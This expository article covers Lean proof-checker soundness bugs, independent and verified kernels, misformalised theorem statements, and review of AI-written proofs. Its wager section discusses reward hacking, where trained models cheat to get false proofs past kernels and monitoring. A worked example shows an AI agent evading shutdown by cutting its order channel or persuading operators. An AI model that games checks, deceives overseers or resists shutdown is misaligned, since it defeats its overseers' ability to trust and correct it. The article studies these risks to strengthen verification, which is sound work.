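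Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* on 1 August 2026. According to his account, Kiran Gopinathan cut the disproof down to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The Lean team posted a fix an hour later, and Lean's release notes show that a corrected version came out the same day.

Two unrelated faults had let the proof through. Lean's kernel skipped a check on certain nested types, so it could miss an invalid expression there. The old version of nanoda did examine that part, but a different fault made it accept the kind of invalid expression used in the Collatz proof. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's fault, and nanoda had a fix about a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

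Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find both faults had recently become available.

De Moura classes the Lean bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in the underlying logic. It could be reached only through a metaprogram that sent a definition straight to the kernel, because the elaborator would otherwise have caught the error. Some people therefore proposed restricting metaprograms. De Moura thinks this would not address the real problem, since an attacker could also write compiled files directly or tamper with memory. The kernel should be safe without relying on another program to filter its input.

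Daniel Selsam at OpenAI soon found several more bugs by searching the kernel with an AI model that specialised in cybersecurity. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list the fixes and identify two bugs, the Collatz bug and one other, that mattered to people who used Comparator without also running a checker such as nanoda. The release notes of 21 August describe another batch of bugs, including one that an OpenAI agent used to produce two working proofs of a contradiction. De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August.

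The following table lists five of the bugs and whether they also got past nanoda.

| Fixed | Fault in Lean | Did it get past nanoda? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | A missing check on some nested types (the Collatz bug) | Only an outdated version, through a separate fault |
| 10 August | A failure to recognise some types as logical statements | No |
| 21 August | Earlier comparisons could change the result of later ones | No |
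| 21 August | A faulty test of whether an expression is a logical statement | Yes |
| 21 August | Memory corruption on computers with at least 18 GB of free memory | No |

The memory fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The same release replaced an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because bugs in it could make Lean give wrong answers in rare cases. A kernel relies on a lot of other software, even though people often describe it as small enough to trust.

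### Is a second checker worth having?

Responding to the Collatz episode, Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Lean stores a complete proof term for every theorem, partly so that other programs can check it, and these terms take up a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. In the Collatz episode, independent checking failed along with Lean's kernel.

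Isabelle and its relatives do not need to keep such terms. They use a programming language in which only the kernel's functions can create a theorem, so other code cannot forge one. Paulson's deeper complaint is that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle starts from a few simple principles and constructs inductive types from them, outside the kernel. The work is tedious, but a mistake in it cannot introduce a contradiction. Lean builds the rules for inductive types into the kernel, which is where the Collatz bug was. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle, his own system, has had soundness bugs too, and he recommends the simpler HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

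De Moura sees the same episode as support for independent checkers, because the false proof required a different bug in each of two programs. He concludes that people who rely on a second checker must keep both programs up to date.

The August bugs mostly favour de Moura, because nanoda rejected false proofs that Lean's kernel had accepted, which Paulson had never seen a second checker do. But people and AI systems had built these proofs deliberately while looking for bugs. Nobody found the bugs by noticing that nanoda and Lean gave different verdicts on a proof submitted in earnest, so Paulson's observation may still hold for ordinary use. That observation was never strong evidence against second checkers, because they can catch only what the first checker misses, and until 2026 people knew of very few such cases in Lean.

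As with human reviewers, a second checker helps most if it has little in common with the first. The Collatz bug was also in lean4lean, because Carneiro had carried over the official kernel's treatment of inductive types. But Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the August fault that affected both Lean and nanoda.

An attacker needs a usable fault in every checker and must exploit them all in one proof, as the Collatz proof did. But an AI model that can find a fault in one checker can probably find faults in the others, so even checkers that share no code protect less against an attacker than against honest mistakes.

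### Many checkers and verified kernels

The Lean FRO first responded by encouraging the development of more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena runs them all on the same tests and ranks them mainly by how few invalid proofs they accept. In late November 2026 it had 36 checkers, written in languages that included COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting system TeX. The tests included 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and some corner cases with no agreed answer. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but some newer checkers accepted a few.

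A perfect score mainly shows that a checker lacks the faults people already know about. The Collatz exploit, for example, is now one of the tests. Breitner concluded that the real remedy was a verified checker, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Carneiro had been working towards this with lean4lean for years. De Moura says that trying to finish the verification would have exposed the Collatz bug, but the work had not yet reached inductive types.

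Breitner wanted a faster route, so on 30 July he asked Claude to build a checker that would use set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, to justify every step it took. The checker eventually handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use and he abandoned it. One part survived as a separate tool, lean-inductive-models, which reconstructs Lean's inductive types from a handful of basic ones and proves that the expected rules hold. This is much closer to the approach Paulson recommends. The tool caught both contradictions that the OpenAI agent had produced.

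This work produced a verified checker called con-leche. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, calls it the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets every Lean type as a set and every term of that type as a member of the set. The checker cannot accept a proof of a false statement, because the statement corresponds to the empty set and its proof would have to be a member of that set.

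This rules out programming mistakes of the kind that caused the Collatz bug, at least in the checking algorithm. It leaves several assumptions:

- The set theory behind the interpretation must be consistent. In earlier work, which *Lean4Lean* summarises, Carneiro used the standard axioms with the addition of "inaccessible cardinals", sets so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so some outside assumption is unavoidable.
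- The proof about con-leche must be correct. Lean's official kernel checked it, which is slightly circular, although anyone can recheck it with other kernels. Someone also has to confirm that the theorem says what its description promises.
- The compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program must not introduce errors.

To guard against faults in the compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Either kernel might still be affected by a fault in its own language's compiler, but the same fault is very unlikely to occur in both compilers. Checking a proof with both kernels therefore gives much better protection than using either alone, although a mistake in the set theory would undermine both.

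Since October 2026 Lean has included the proof checkers nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command `lake check --paranoid` exports a project and checks it with all four and with the official kernel, plus a version of that kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption. De Moura reports that con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. In the Arena's November tests, con-leche gave no verdict on nine of the 247 proofs and judged the rest correctly. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared that month, Lean users ran con-leche on it.

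Size is now a bigger obstacle to rechecking than speed. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, but one recent Lean project has more than 50 million, and people have proposed libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current way of exporting proofs to outside checkers does not work for projects that large. The longest AI-written proofs, which people are least able to read, may therefore be the hardest to recheck.

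### A wager on AI-written proofs

In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof would fool experts within a year. The pessimist wins if someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it on the users' chat, and at least 48 hours pass before anyone discovers that it is flawed. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement. The loser will pay a charity of the winner's choice.

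The pessimist has about eight years of experience with formal methods and works in computer security. AI companies use reinforcement learning to train models, rewarding them for solutions that a program can check, and Lean proofs suit this method almost perfectly. But reinforcement learning has repeatedly produced models that get the reward by cheating. The pessimist sees no reason why Lean should be an exception and suspects that models may have already cheated there. It is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all of the reported bugs because someone asked them to, or found some while trying to cheat.

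Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. His account is useful because he is close to the problem, but AI companies do most of their training in private, where he would not see such attempts.

The optimist, who writes and reviews metaprograms for Mathlib, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating. The disagreement is about whether a cheat could stay hidden for two days once experts were looking. Metaprograms let inspectors examine a suspicious proof in many ways, and an exploit that gets past the kernel will probably look strange in at least one of them. For example, if someone writes out the invalid definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error at once. Code that interferes with elaboration is also usually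 easy to spot, and a simple text search can find much of it. If the fault is in the kernel, the exported file must contain the invalid term, and inspectors can study that file without running any hostile code.

Even the pessimist accepts that everyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could tell that it was not legitimate. The optimist worries most that a small exploit would be much harder to find in 100 million lines. The optimist also admits to having thought less about misformalisation, which no kernel can detect and which may be the pessimist's best chance of winning.

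The bet covers only proofs that attract at least two experts. Whoever wins, a flaw in a proof that nobody reads could last far longer than 48 hours.

Both bettors think the question matters for AI safety. Some plans for making AI safe rely on formal proofs, and those plans would fail if a model could get a false proof past the checkers. Also, if a model earns rewards by getting false proofs past both Lean's kernel and the company's monitoring systems, training will reinforce whatever made that work, and the resulting model could probably deceive many people.

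They want AI companies to be careful about how they use Lean in training, and funders to support the people who maintain and verify its kernels. They would also like soundness bugs to receive CVE numbers, the public identifiers that the security industry uses to track known vulnerabilities. The Collatz bug has one, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* rates the bug's severity at 6.8 out of 10.

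## Checking that the theorem says what is claimed

A kernel cannot detect a misformalisation, because it receives only the formal statement and its proof, not the English description of the theorem. The Lean Language Reference acknowledges this limit. Additional kernels do not remove it, because they all receive the same input.

In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny ran the usual automatic checks on six faulty Lean files. The checks caught an added axiom, a `sorry` and a setting that turned the kernel off. The other three files passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, and only a person who read the statements and definitions would have noticed the faults. One file proved that 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system whose only member is 0, so that 2 and 5 are the same number. Another proved the same equation after redefining the plus sign to add an extra 1. The last proved that 1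 is prime, using a definition that left out the requirement that a prime be at least 2.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives an example of a Lean statement that looks like this theorem but is not. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : Nat, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : Nat, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
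```

The last line covers all n, a, b and c of type `Nat`, Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides of the equation are 0, so the statement is false. The code still compiles because it only defines a statement, and Lean lets people define false ones.

Anyone who tried to prove this version would fail and probably discover the mistake. But they could prove in Lean that the statement is false, and someone might then carelessly issue a press release announcing a machine-checked refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

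Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. Suppose the author remembers the problem with zero and adds a condition that a × b × c must be greater than 0, but types `<` instead of `>`:

```lean
∀ n : Nat, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : Nat, a * b * c < 0 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

No natural numbers have a negative product, so nothing meets the condition and the statement is vacuously true. Its proof takes one line and every kernel will accept it, whereas the version with the correct sign took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. An AI system rewarded for finished proofs will succeed far more often on statements with this kind of mistake than on correct ones, so the mistake is likely to be over-represented among its successes.

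### Four questions about a proof "checked in Lean"

The Xena post lists four questions to ask about any Lean code that supposedly proves a theorem, especially if an AI system wrote it.

| Question | Can a machine answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | No, someone has to read both |
| Does the code compile? | Yes, given a powerful enough computer |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Yes, with a tool such as Comparator |
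| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? | Partly, because other kernels may reject the proof but could share the bug |

Outside reviewers may not have a computer that can even compile the code. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer quickly ran out of memory. The author refused to make any claims about the proof without seeing it compile, so Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most potential reviewers would have needed similar help.

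Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to 26 Lean files on a website written by an AI model. Six kernels accepted all 26. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, but both were repaired without changing any theorem. Comparing the site's text with the theorems revealed more problems. Thirteen sentences claimed more than the files proved, and the review listed another twenty mismatches to deal with later. In most of those twenty, the file proved a result about its own definition, but the web page presented it as a fact about whatever the definition was supposed to represent.

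AI agents did that reading, so software can at least attempt the comparison. But an agent's verdict is a judgement, like a human reader's, and no kernel can confirm it.

### OpenAI's release of 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers, all produced by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems in mathematics. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add others as it obtained them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes the repository's warning that some results without Lean versions "could have issues".

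Xena counted 290 results with Lean code in November, about 40% of the 722 papers. The same post also gives the share as around 45%, which would be 325 papers, but that figure may refer to problems instead. Two days after the release, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported that Lean had checked the main result of 162 manuscripts, or 22%. But 162 is also 44% of the 372 problems, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* gives one Lean badge to each group of papers on a problem. Any count also depends on its date, since OpenAI planned to keep adding Lean code.

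For about 38 of the 290, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Xena considers impressive but is not the conjecture. The repository includes the statement of this corollary in its challenge files for Comparator. A reader could therefore run Comparator, get a pass and still have no machine-checked evidence for the conjecture.

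OpenAI never said the code for these papers covered the main theorems. Xena's author suspects the company released the papers before some of the formalisations were finished. That seems a fair reading, but readers can't tell a complete formalisation from a partial one when both are labelled only "Lean".

That leaves about 250 results whose code does state the main theorem. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) observed that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. The checks were still incomplete in November, though Xena knew of no reason to expect failures.

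OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected a proof with that error. But the withdrawals don't show how often the formal statements in the rest of the release differ from what the papers claim, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

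### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

Some formal statements are easy to check. One of OpenAI's papers proves in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians could not previously rule them out. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib. Leech and colleagues conclude that this leaves little room for rigging.

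The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. Groups are mathematical structures that describe symmetry, and finite simple groups are the basic pieces from which all finite groups are built. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof. The file stating the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully.

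According to the post, the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This reasoning works for some errors. If the definition of one sporadic group accidentally described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and, if Lean is sound, impossible to prove. But if one of the definitions were so broad that it covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be true and easy to prove. A successful proof is therefore good evidence that the list includes every finite simple group, but somebody still has to read the definitions to check that none of them is too broad.

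When a conjecture is still open, there is no proof to help show that its formal statement says what is claimed. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A mistake in that code might go unnoticed until someone proves the statement and others ask what exactly was proved.

Tau Ceti uses AI reviewers, and TauCetiProject gives them adversarial instructions to find misformalisations and vacuous statements. This is better than asking them whether the code looks right, although an AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

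Demand for review is likely to grow. Hales reports that a project launched in September 2026 aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code, and that its founder has invited people to imagine a trillion lines. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation if people do it well, but warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library could do this, because every later theorem that used it would inherit the error.

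### How reviewers test a statement

The reviewer must first find everything the statement depends on. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, proposes tracing the main theorem back through its definitions and copying them into a small project without the proofs. People then inspect this project by hand. It serves the same purpose as Comparator's challenge file.

Rute also asks how far back a reviewer needs to trace definitions, and whether even Mathlib's deserve blind trust. A reviewer could stop at common definitions about which people have proved many theorems, since an error there would probably have caused problems already. But Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, or fewer than three theorems per definition, so its less popular definitions may have had little such testing.

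Once reviewers have the definitions, they can test them by proving easy consequences. A good definition of "prime" should let them prove that 2 is prime and that 1 and 9 are not. The faulty definition in Sonny's file would fail on 1. Rute cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project that formalised a difficult modern theorem in Lean, as a model for this. It included small theorems that, like a programmer's unit tests, checked what each definition meant. AI can write the proofs, because the kernel will check them. People then only have to read the tests, which are usually much simpler than the definitions.

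A reviewer can also try to refute the statement. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman recommends this in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), which argues that a Lean certificate is an unsatisfying substitute for human scepticism. Friedman borrows an example from the writer and mathematician David Bessis, in which anyone who doubts that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice should try to picture a third crossing, and will come to see why there can't be one. For a formal statement, the reviewer looks for values that make it false, like the zeros in the Fermat example, and should also look for at least one case that meets all the theorem's conditions. If there are no such cases, as in the version with the mistyped sign, the theorem is vacuous.

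Extreme cases, such as zero, an empty list or a process that never starts, are worth checking separately because Lean's conventions can give surprising results. For example, Lean defines division by zero to give 0 so that division always has an answer. If a company defines a system's failure rate as the number of failures divided by the number of tests, Lean will accept a proof that an untested system has a failure rate of 0.

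Reviewers can also ask two people to formalise the same informal claim without seeing each other's work, then try to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. Lean's kernel can check that proof. If the versions are not equivalent, at least one is wrong or the informal claim was ambiguous. But two people who both forgot that Lean's natural numbers include zero would write equivalent versions of the same false statement, and two copies of one AI model might do the same.

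### "The agent never resists shutdown"

Suppose a company announces a machine-checked proof that its AI agent never resists shutdown. The proof is about possible runs of the agent, each of which is a step-by-step record of what happens:

```lean
structure Run where
  isOn     : Nat → Prop  -- the agent is switched on at step t
  gotOrder : Nat → Prop  -- a shutdown order reaches it at step t
  acts     : Nat → Prop  -- the agent does something at step t
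  off_idle : ∀ t, ¬ isOn t → ¬ acts t
```

The last line builds in the reasonable assumption that an agent does nothing while it is switched off. The company now has to define "resists". One of its engineers takes the word to mean carrying on after being shut down:

```lean
def Resists (r : Run) : Prop :=
  ∃ t, ¬ r.isOn t ∧ r.acts t

theorem never_resists (r : Run) : ¬ Resists r :=
  fun ⟨t, off, act⟩ => r.off_idle t off act
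```

Under this definition, an agent resists if it acts at some step while switched off. The model already rules that out, so the proof takes one line. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works, so it would be just as valid for an agent that fought its operators at every opportunity.

A colleague notices this and proposes that an agent resists if a shutdown order reaches it and it is still on at the next step:

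```lean
def Resists (r : Run) : Prop :=
  ∃ t, r.gotOrder t ∧ r.isOn (t + 1)
```

This definition is much better, since an agent that ignores its orders now counts as resisting. But suppose the agent begins every run by cutting the connection that carries the orders. No order reaches it, so the company can easily prove that it never resists. The theorem is true of this agent, even though customers thought the company had excluded behaviour like cutting the connection.

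The four tests expose different faults in these definitions:

- **Easy consequences.** A reviewer tries to prove that an agent resists if it receives an order at step 5 and is still on at step 6. This is impossible with the engineer's definition if the agent stays on throughout, but immediate with the colleague's.
- **Refutation.** The reviewer looks for any run in which an agent resists. With the engineer's definition there are none. With the colleague's there are plenty, so the reviewer has to think of an agent that obviously resists and see whether the definition catches it.
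- **Extreme cases.** The reviewer considers a run in which no order ever arrives. With the colleague's definition the agent then cannot resist, whatever it does. The reviewer should ask why no order arrived, and one possible reason is that the agent prevented it.
- **Two formalisations.** A second team works from the same English sentence and records when the operators send an order, not when it reaches the agent. The attempt to prove the two versions equivalent breaks down on runs in which an order goes missing.

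Suppose the company adopts the second team's idea and says that an agent resists if it is still on ten steps after the operators send a shutdown order. The agent that cuts its connection now counts as resisting, but so does an agent whose connection fails in a storm. The company could assume in the theorem that the connection always works, but then the theorem would no longer cover an agent that cuts it. The assumption has to exclude only failures that the agent did not cause, so the company also has to define "cause".

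Even that version would miss an agent that talks its operators out of sending the order. Some people would call that resistance, and others would say an agent should be free to argue its case. Mathematicians rarely face this problem with a famous theorem, because they have usually agreed on what its words mean. In the discussion that Rute started, Tyler Josephson was preparing to formalise results in science. He expected more trouble with meaning there than in mathematics, because the work needs many new definitions and the literature is less precise. Words such as "resists" are less precise still. A Lean expert can tell the company's customers that the theorem permits persuasion, but the customers have to decide whether they can accept that.

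## Repositories, issue trackers and routes for contributors

Someone who finds a gap in a definition like "resists" needs a place to report it, and anyone who relied on the theorem needs to learn that it has changed. Most Lean projects use a public repository and its issue tracker for both. How much an outsider can check depends a good deal on how the maintainers run the repository and tracker.

### From a fixed version to a public correction

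If the company wants outsiders to examine its shutdown theorem, it should first name an exact version. A repository stores its history as commits, which are saved versions that each have a 40-character identifier calculated from their contents. Anyone with the identifier can retrieve the same files. Without it, reviewers may approve a definition that the company later rewrites or report a fault that it has already removed.

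The version of Lean also matters. The Lean community advises that a standalone file is not enough, because Lean has a new release every month and Mathlib changes many times a day. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of completed Lean projects that AI agents maintain as Lean and Mathlib change. One upgrade stopped 97 of its 191 projects from compiling. The repairs got the archive through the upgrade but also strengthened the assumptions of some supporting results, so a repaired proof can establish slightly less than the original did. Readers can find this out only by comparing the two versions.

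Next, the company should put the theorem and its definitions in a short file like Comparator's challenge file. Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, limits this file to 1,000 lines and lets it import definitions only from Lean, Mathlib and two other libraries. A reviewer can read a file of that length in an afternoon. If the theorem and its definitions are scattered through a large project, the reviewer has to piece them together first, and most will give up.

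Automatic checks should run on every proposed change and, at a minimum, compile the project and reject `sorry` and unexpected axioms. Mathlib adds linters, programs that look for bad style and common mistakes. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) counts 53 of them. An experimental one warns about subtraction of natural numbers, which surprises newcomers because 3 − 5 is 0 in Lean. A bot merges a change only if the whole library still passes. Without such checks, people spend time finding faults that a program could have found, and one contributor can break another's proof without noticing.

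Outsiders also need instructions on how to build the project, what a useful report contains and who decides what is accepted. Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's repository of mathematical problems stated in Lean, has separate instructions for AI coding tools. Most of its recent submissions involve such tools, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about the project. Without instructions, contributors learn the rules by having their work rejected, which wastes their time and the maintainers'.

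Somebody has to notice each new report and find a person competent to judge it. Maintainers call this triage, and labels make it easier. Mathlib labels each pull request that adds new content with its area of mathematics and has been experimenting with software that suggests a reviewer who knows that area. GitHub, the site that hosts the repository, shows when a pull request was last updated, but a comment from anyone resets that date, so a request can look active for months while nobody reviews it. Mathlib's contributors built a dashboard that shows how long each request has spent waiting for review.

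When maintainers correct a fault, they should keep the faulty version available. Formal Conjectures publishes numbered releases and never changes them, so each correction appears only in the next release. Anyone who used an old statement can look up what was wrong with it. If the maintainers overwrote the statement, someone who had proved the old version might mistakenly believe they had proved the new one.

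### Four projects with different reviewers

Mathlib, Formal Conjectures, Palomar and the AI-written library Tau Ceti all follow most of these steps, but they differ greatly on who should read the statements. Ilin measured the two libraries in September 2026. The figure for Palomar is a guess based on the number of an entry dated 4 December.

| Project | Size | Who writes it | Who reviews the statements |
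|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.3 million lines | A community of users | People, for every change |
| Formal Conjectures | 7,559 statements | Volunteers and people DeepMind pays, mostly with AI tools | People, for every change, with help from AI |
| Palomar | Perhaps 89 entries | Anyone with a finished proof | A language model |
| Tau Ceti | 1.5 million lines | AI agents | AI agents, following rules that people wrote |

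Mathlib has always depended on a small group of maintainers. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) reports eleven, and *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020) warned that the library's growth was threatening to overwhelm them. By August 2025 there were about 30. Anyone may review a pull request, and people who have written useful reviews can join an official group of reviewers. This group recommends pull requests to the maintainers, who always make the final decision. About a third of the pull requests merged in the year to August 2025 had such a recommendation.

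Since the kernel checks the proofs, Mathlib's reviewers can focus on whether a definition is general enough, easy to use and consistent with the rest of the library. Baanen and colleagues also see review as a way to teach newcomers, who can propose code without worrying that they have overlooked something important. Review is slow, and in August 2025 Mathlib had about 1,500 open pull requests, or 50 per maintainer, although some were waiting for their authors or for other changes.

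Reviewers at Formal Conjectures have a harder job, because most of the problems have no formal proof that might expose a bad statement. DeepMind requires a human reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Contributors also write small test theorems for their definitions, and the repository has 2,144 of these. One definition that needed correcting was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd:

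```lean
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, so in x + 1 the coefficients of x², x³ and all higher powers are 0. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the original definition, which required every coefficient to be odd. The corrected version requires this only for powers up to the polynomial's degree. A contributor who had tried to prove that x + 1 has odd coefficients would have found the mistake at once.

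The maintainers have fixed 291 misformalisations and sorted them by cause. In 140 cases the Lean statement misrepresented the original, for instance by leaving out a condition. Another 103 came from overlooking how Lean treats some type or operation, as in the polynomial example, and nine came from misread syntax, such as a misplaced bracket. The other 39 came from the source, which left a convention unstated or contained an error. Corrections of this last kind have gone back to the people who published the problems, including the maintainer of a website that catalogues the problems of Paul Erdős.

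This work helps people check new results because the statement already exists when someone announces a proof. In 2026, people used a statement already in the repository to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. OpenAI used another of the repository's statements, with little more than the notation changed, for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Nobody could have adjusted these statements to suit the proof. A company that announces a safety theorem usually writes both the statement and the proof, so outsiders don't have this protection.

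The Palomar registry accepts finished proofs. A submission consists of a short statement file, a proof of any length, and a plain-language description that includes disclosures such as how the authors used automation (Tao, 2026, *Palomar*). Palomar runs Comparator with two additional kernels, nanoda and con-ron, to confirm that the proof establishes the statement. A language model then judges whether the description matches the statement. Terence Tao, a mathematician on the registry's scientific advisory board, stresses that these checks fall well short of human peer review.

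Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics* publishes each entry's exact statement, the libraries it uses and the review comments. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, observes that registration lets readers identify which version was checked and what the checks covered. This is an improvement on a press release that says "verified in Lean". But Palomar relies on a language model to answer the question that no kernel can, and the model's verdict may change from one run to the next.

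For this step, an earlier registry relied on human experts, whom GasStationManager (2026), in *VibeRegistry / slopnet*, invited to sign off on the statements in AI-written Lean libraries. When another member of the Lean users' chat suggested using language models, GasStationManager replied that this looked harder to get right after brief experiments on related questions, because the models hallucinated so easily. A named expert's signature is better evidence than a model's approval, but experts are scarce. The registry had two entries when it was announced.

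Tau Ceti gives AI the largest role. People write and review the roadmaps, which are plans for what the library should contain, and AI agents write all the Lean code. Other agents review each pull request against public rubrics on matters such as correctness, generality and documentation, and each agent returns a verdict of "approval", "changes requested" or "block". An outsider who doubts a verdict can run the same review with their own AI subscription. People may report faults in the code but are supposed to leave the repairs to AI. The maintainers have built a system to review every pull request automatically but have switched it off, so for now someone has to start each review by hand.

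According to the project's guidance, AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first. Its organisers expect trust to come later, as people prove more theorems with the definitions and connect them to other areas of mathematics. De Millo and colleagues described much the same process in 1979, but assumed people would do the work. If the later theorems also come from AI agents that check only whether Lean accepts a proof, a definition that makes theorems too easy to prove may draw no complaints.

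All four projects deal mainly with mathematics, and their methods may be harder to apply to safety claims. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) began a discussion in which Timothy Chow pointed out that checking a claimed proof of a well-known conjecture is much easier than checking that Lean has validated some obscure lemma in a preprint. The shutdown theorem is more like the obscure lemma. A language model comparing it with the sentence "the agent never resists shutdown" might well approve the version in which the agent cuts the connection, because the Lean code looks like a reasonable reading of the English.

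### Too many submissions and too few readers

AI has made it very easy to write a pull request, but somebody still has to read it. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports that Apache DataFusion, an open-source program for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of people submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Much of the AI-written code that Lamb sees is correct but solves the wrong problem, like a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

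Lamb used to believe that anyone who took the trouble to write a pull request deserved a careful review. Reviewing every pull request carefully became impractical once a short prompt could generate one. In an earlier post, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) complained that some replies to review comments arrived within minutes and appeared to be unedited AI output. DataFusion now limits how many pull requests one person can have open, and Lamb gives priority to people who use the software.

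Other projects report similar trouble. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Their number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days. Only 14% of the contributors disclosed using AI. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer stepped down because AI-written patches were wasting so much time. Academic referees face the same pressure. In November 2026, the public list for STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as either of the previous two conferences received.

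Vanderose's study covers only the requests that maintainers disliked, so it doesn't measure how good AI contributions are in general. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) gives a more favorable account. About 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a program library for text terminals, now involve AI. The early ones often hid a problem without solving it, but over the past year most have been roughly right. SwiftTerm seems to have avoided the floods of requests that DataFusion had, so its maintainer may simply have had more time for each one.

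Mathlib's community has considered sending AI-written work to a separate library. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, discusses a proposal by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin for such a library, called "merely-true". It would accept any change that passed the automatic checks, without human review, as long as the account behind it belonged to an identifiable person or organisation. This would save Mathlib's reviewers a lot of work, but nobody would have to read the definitions.

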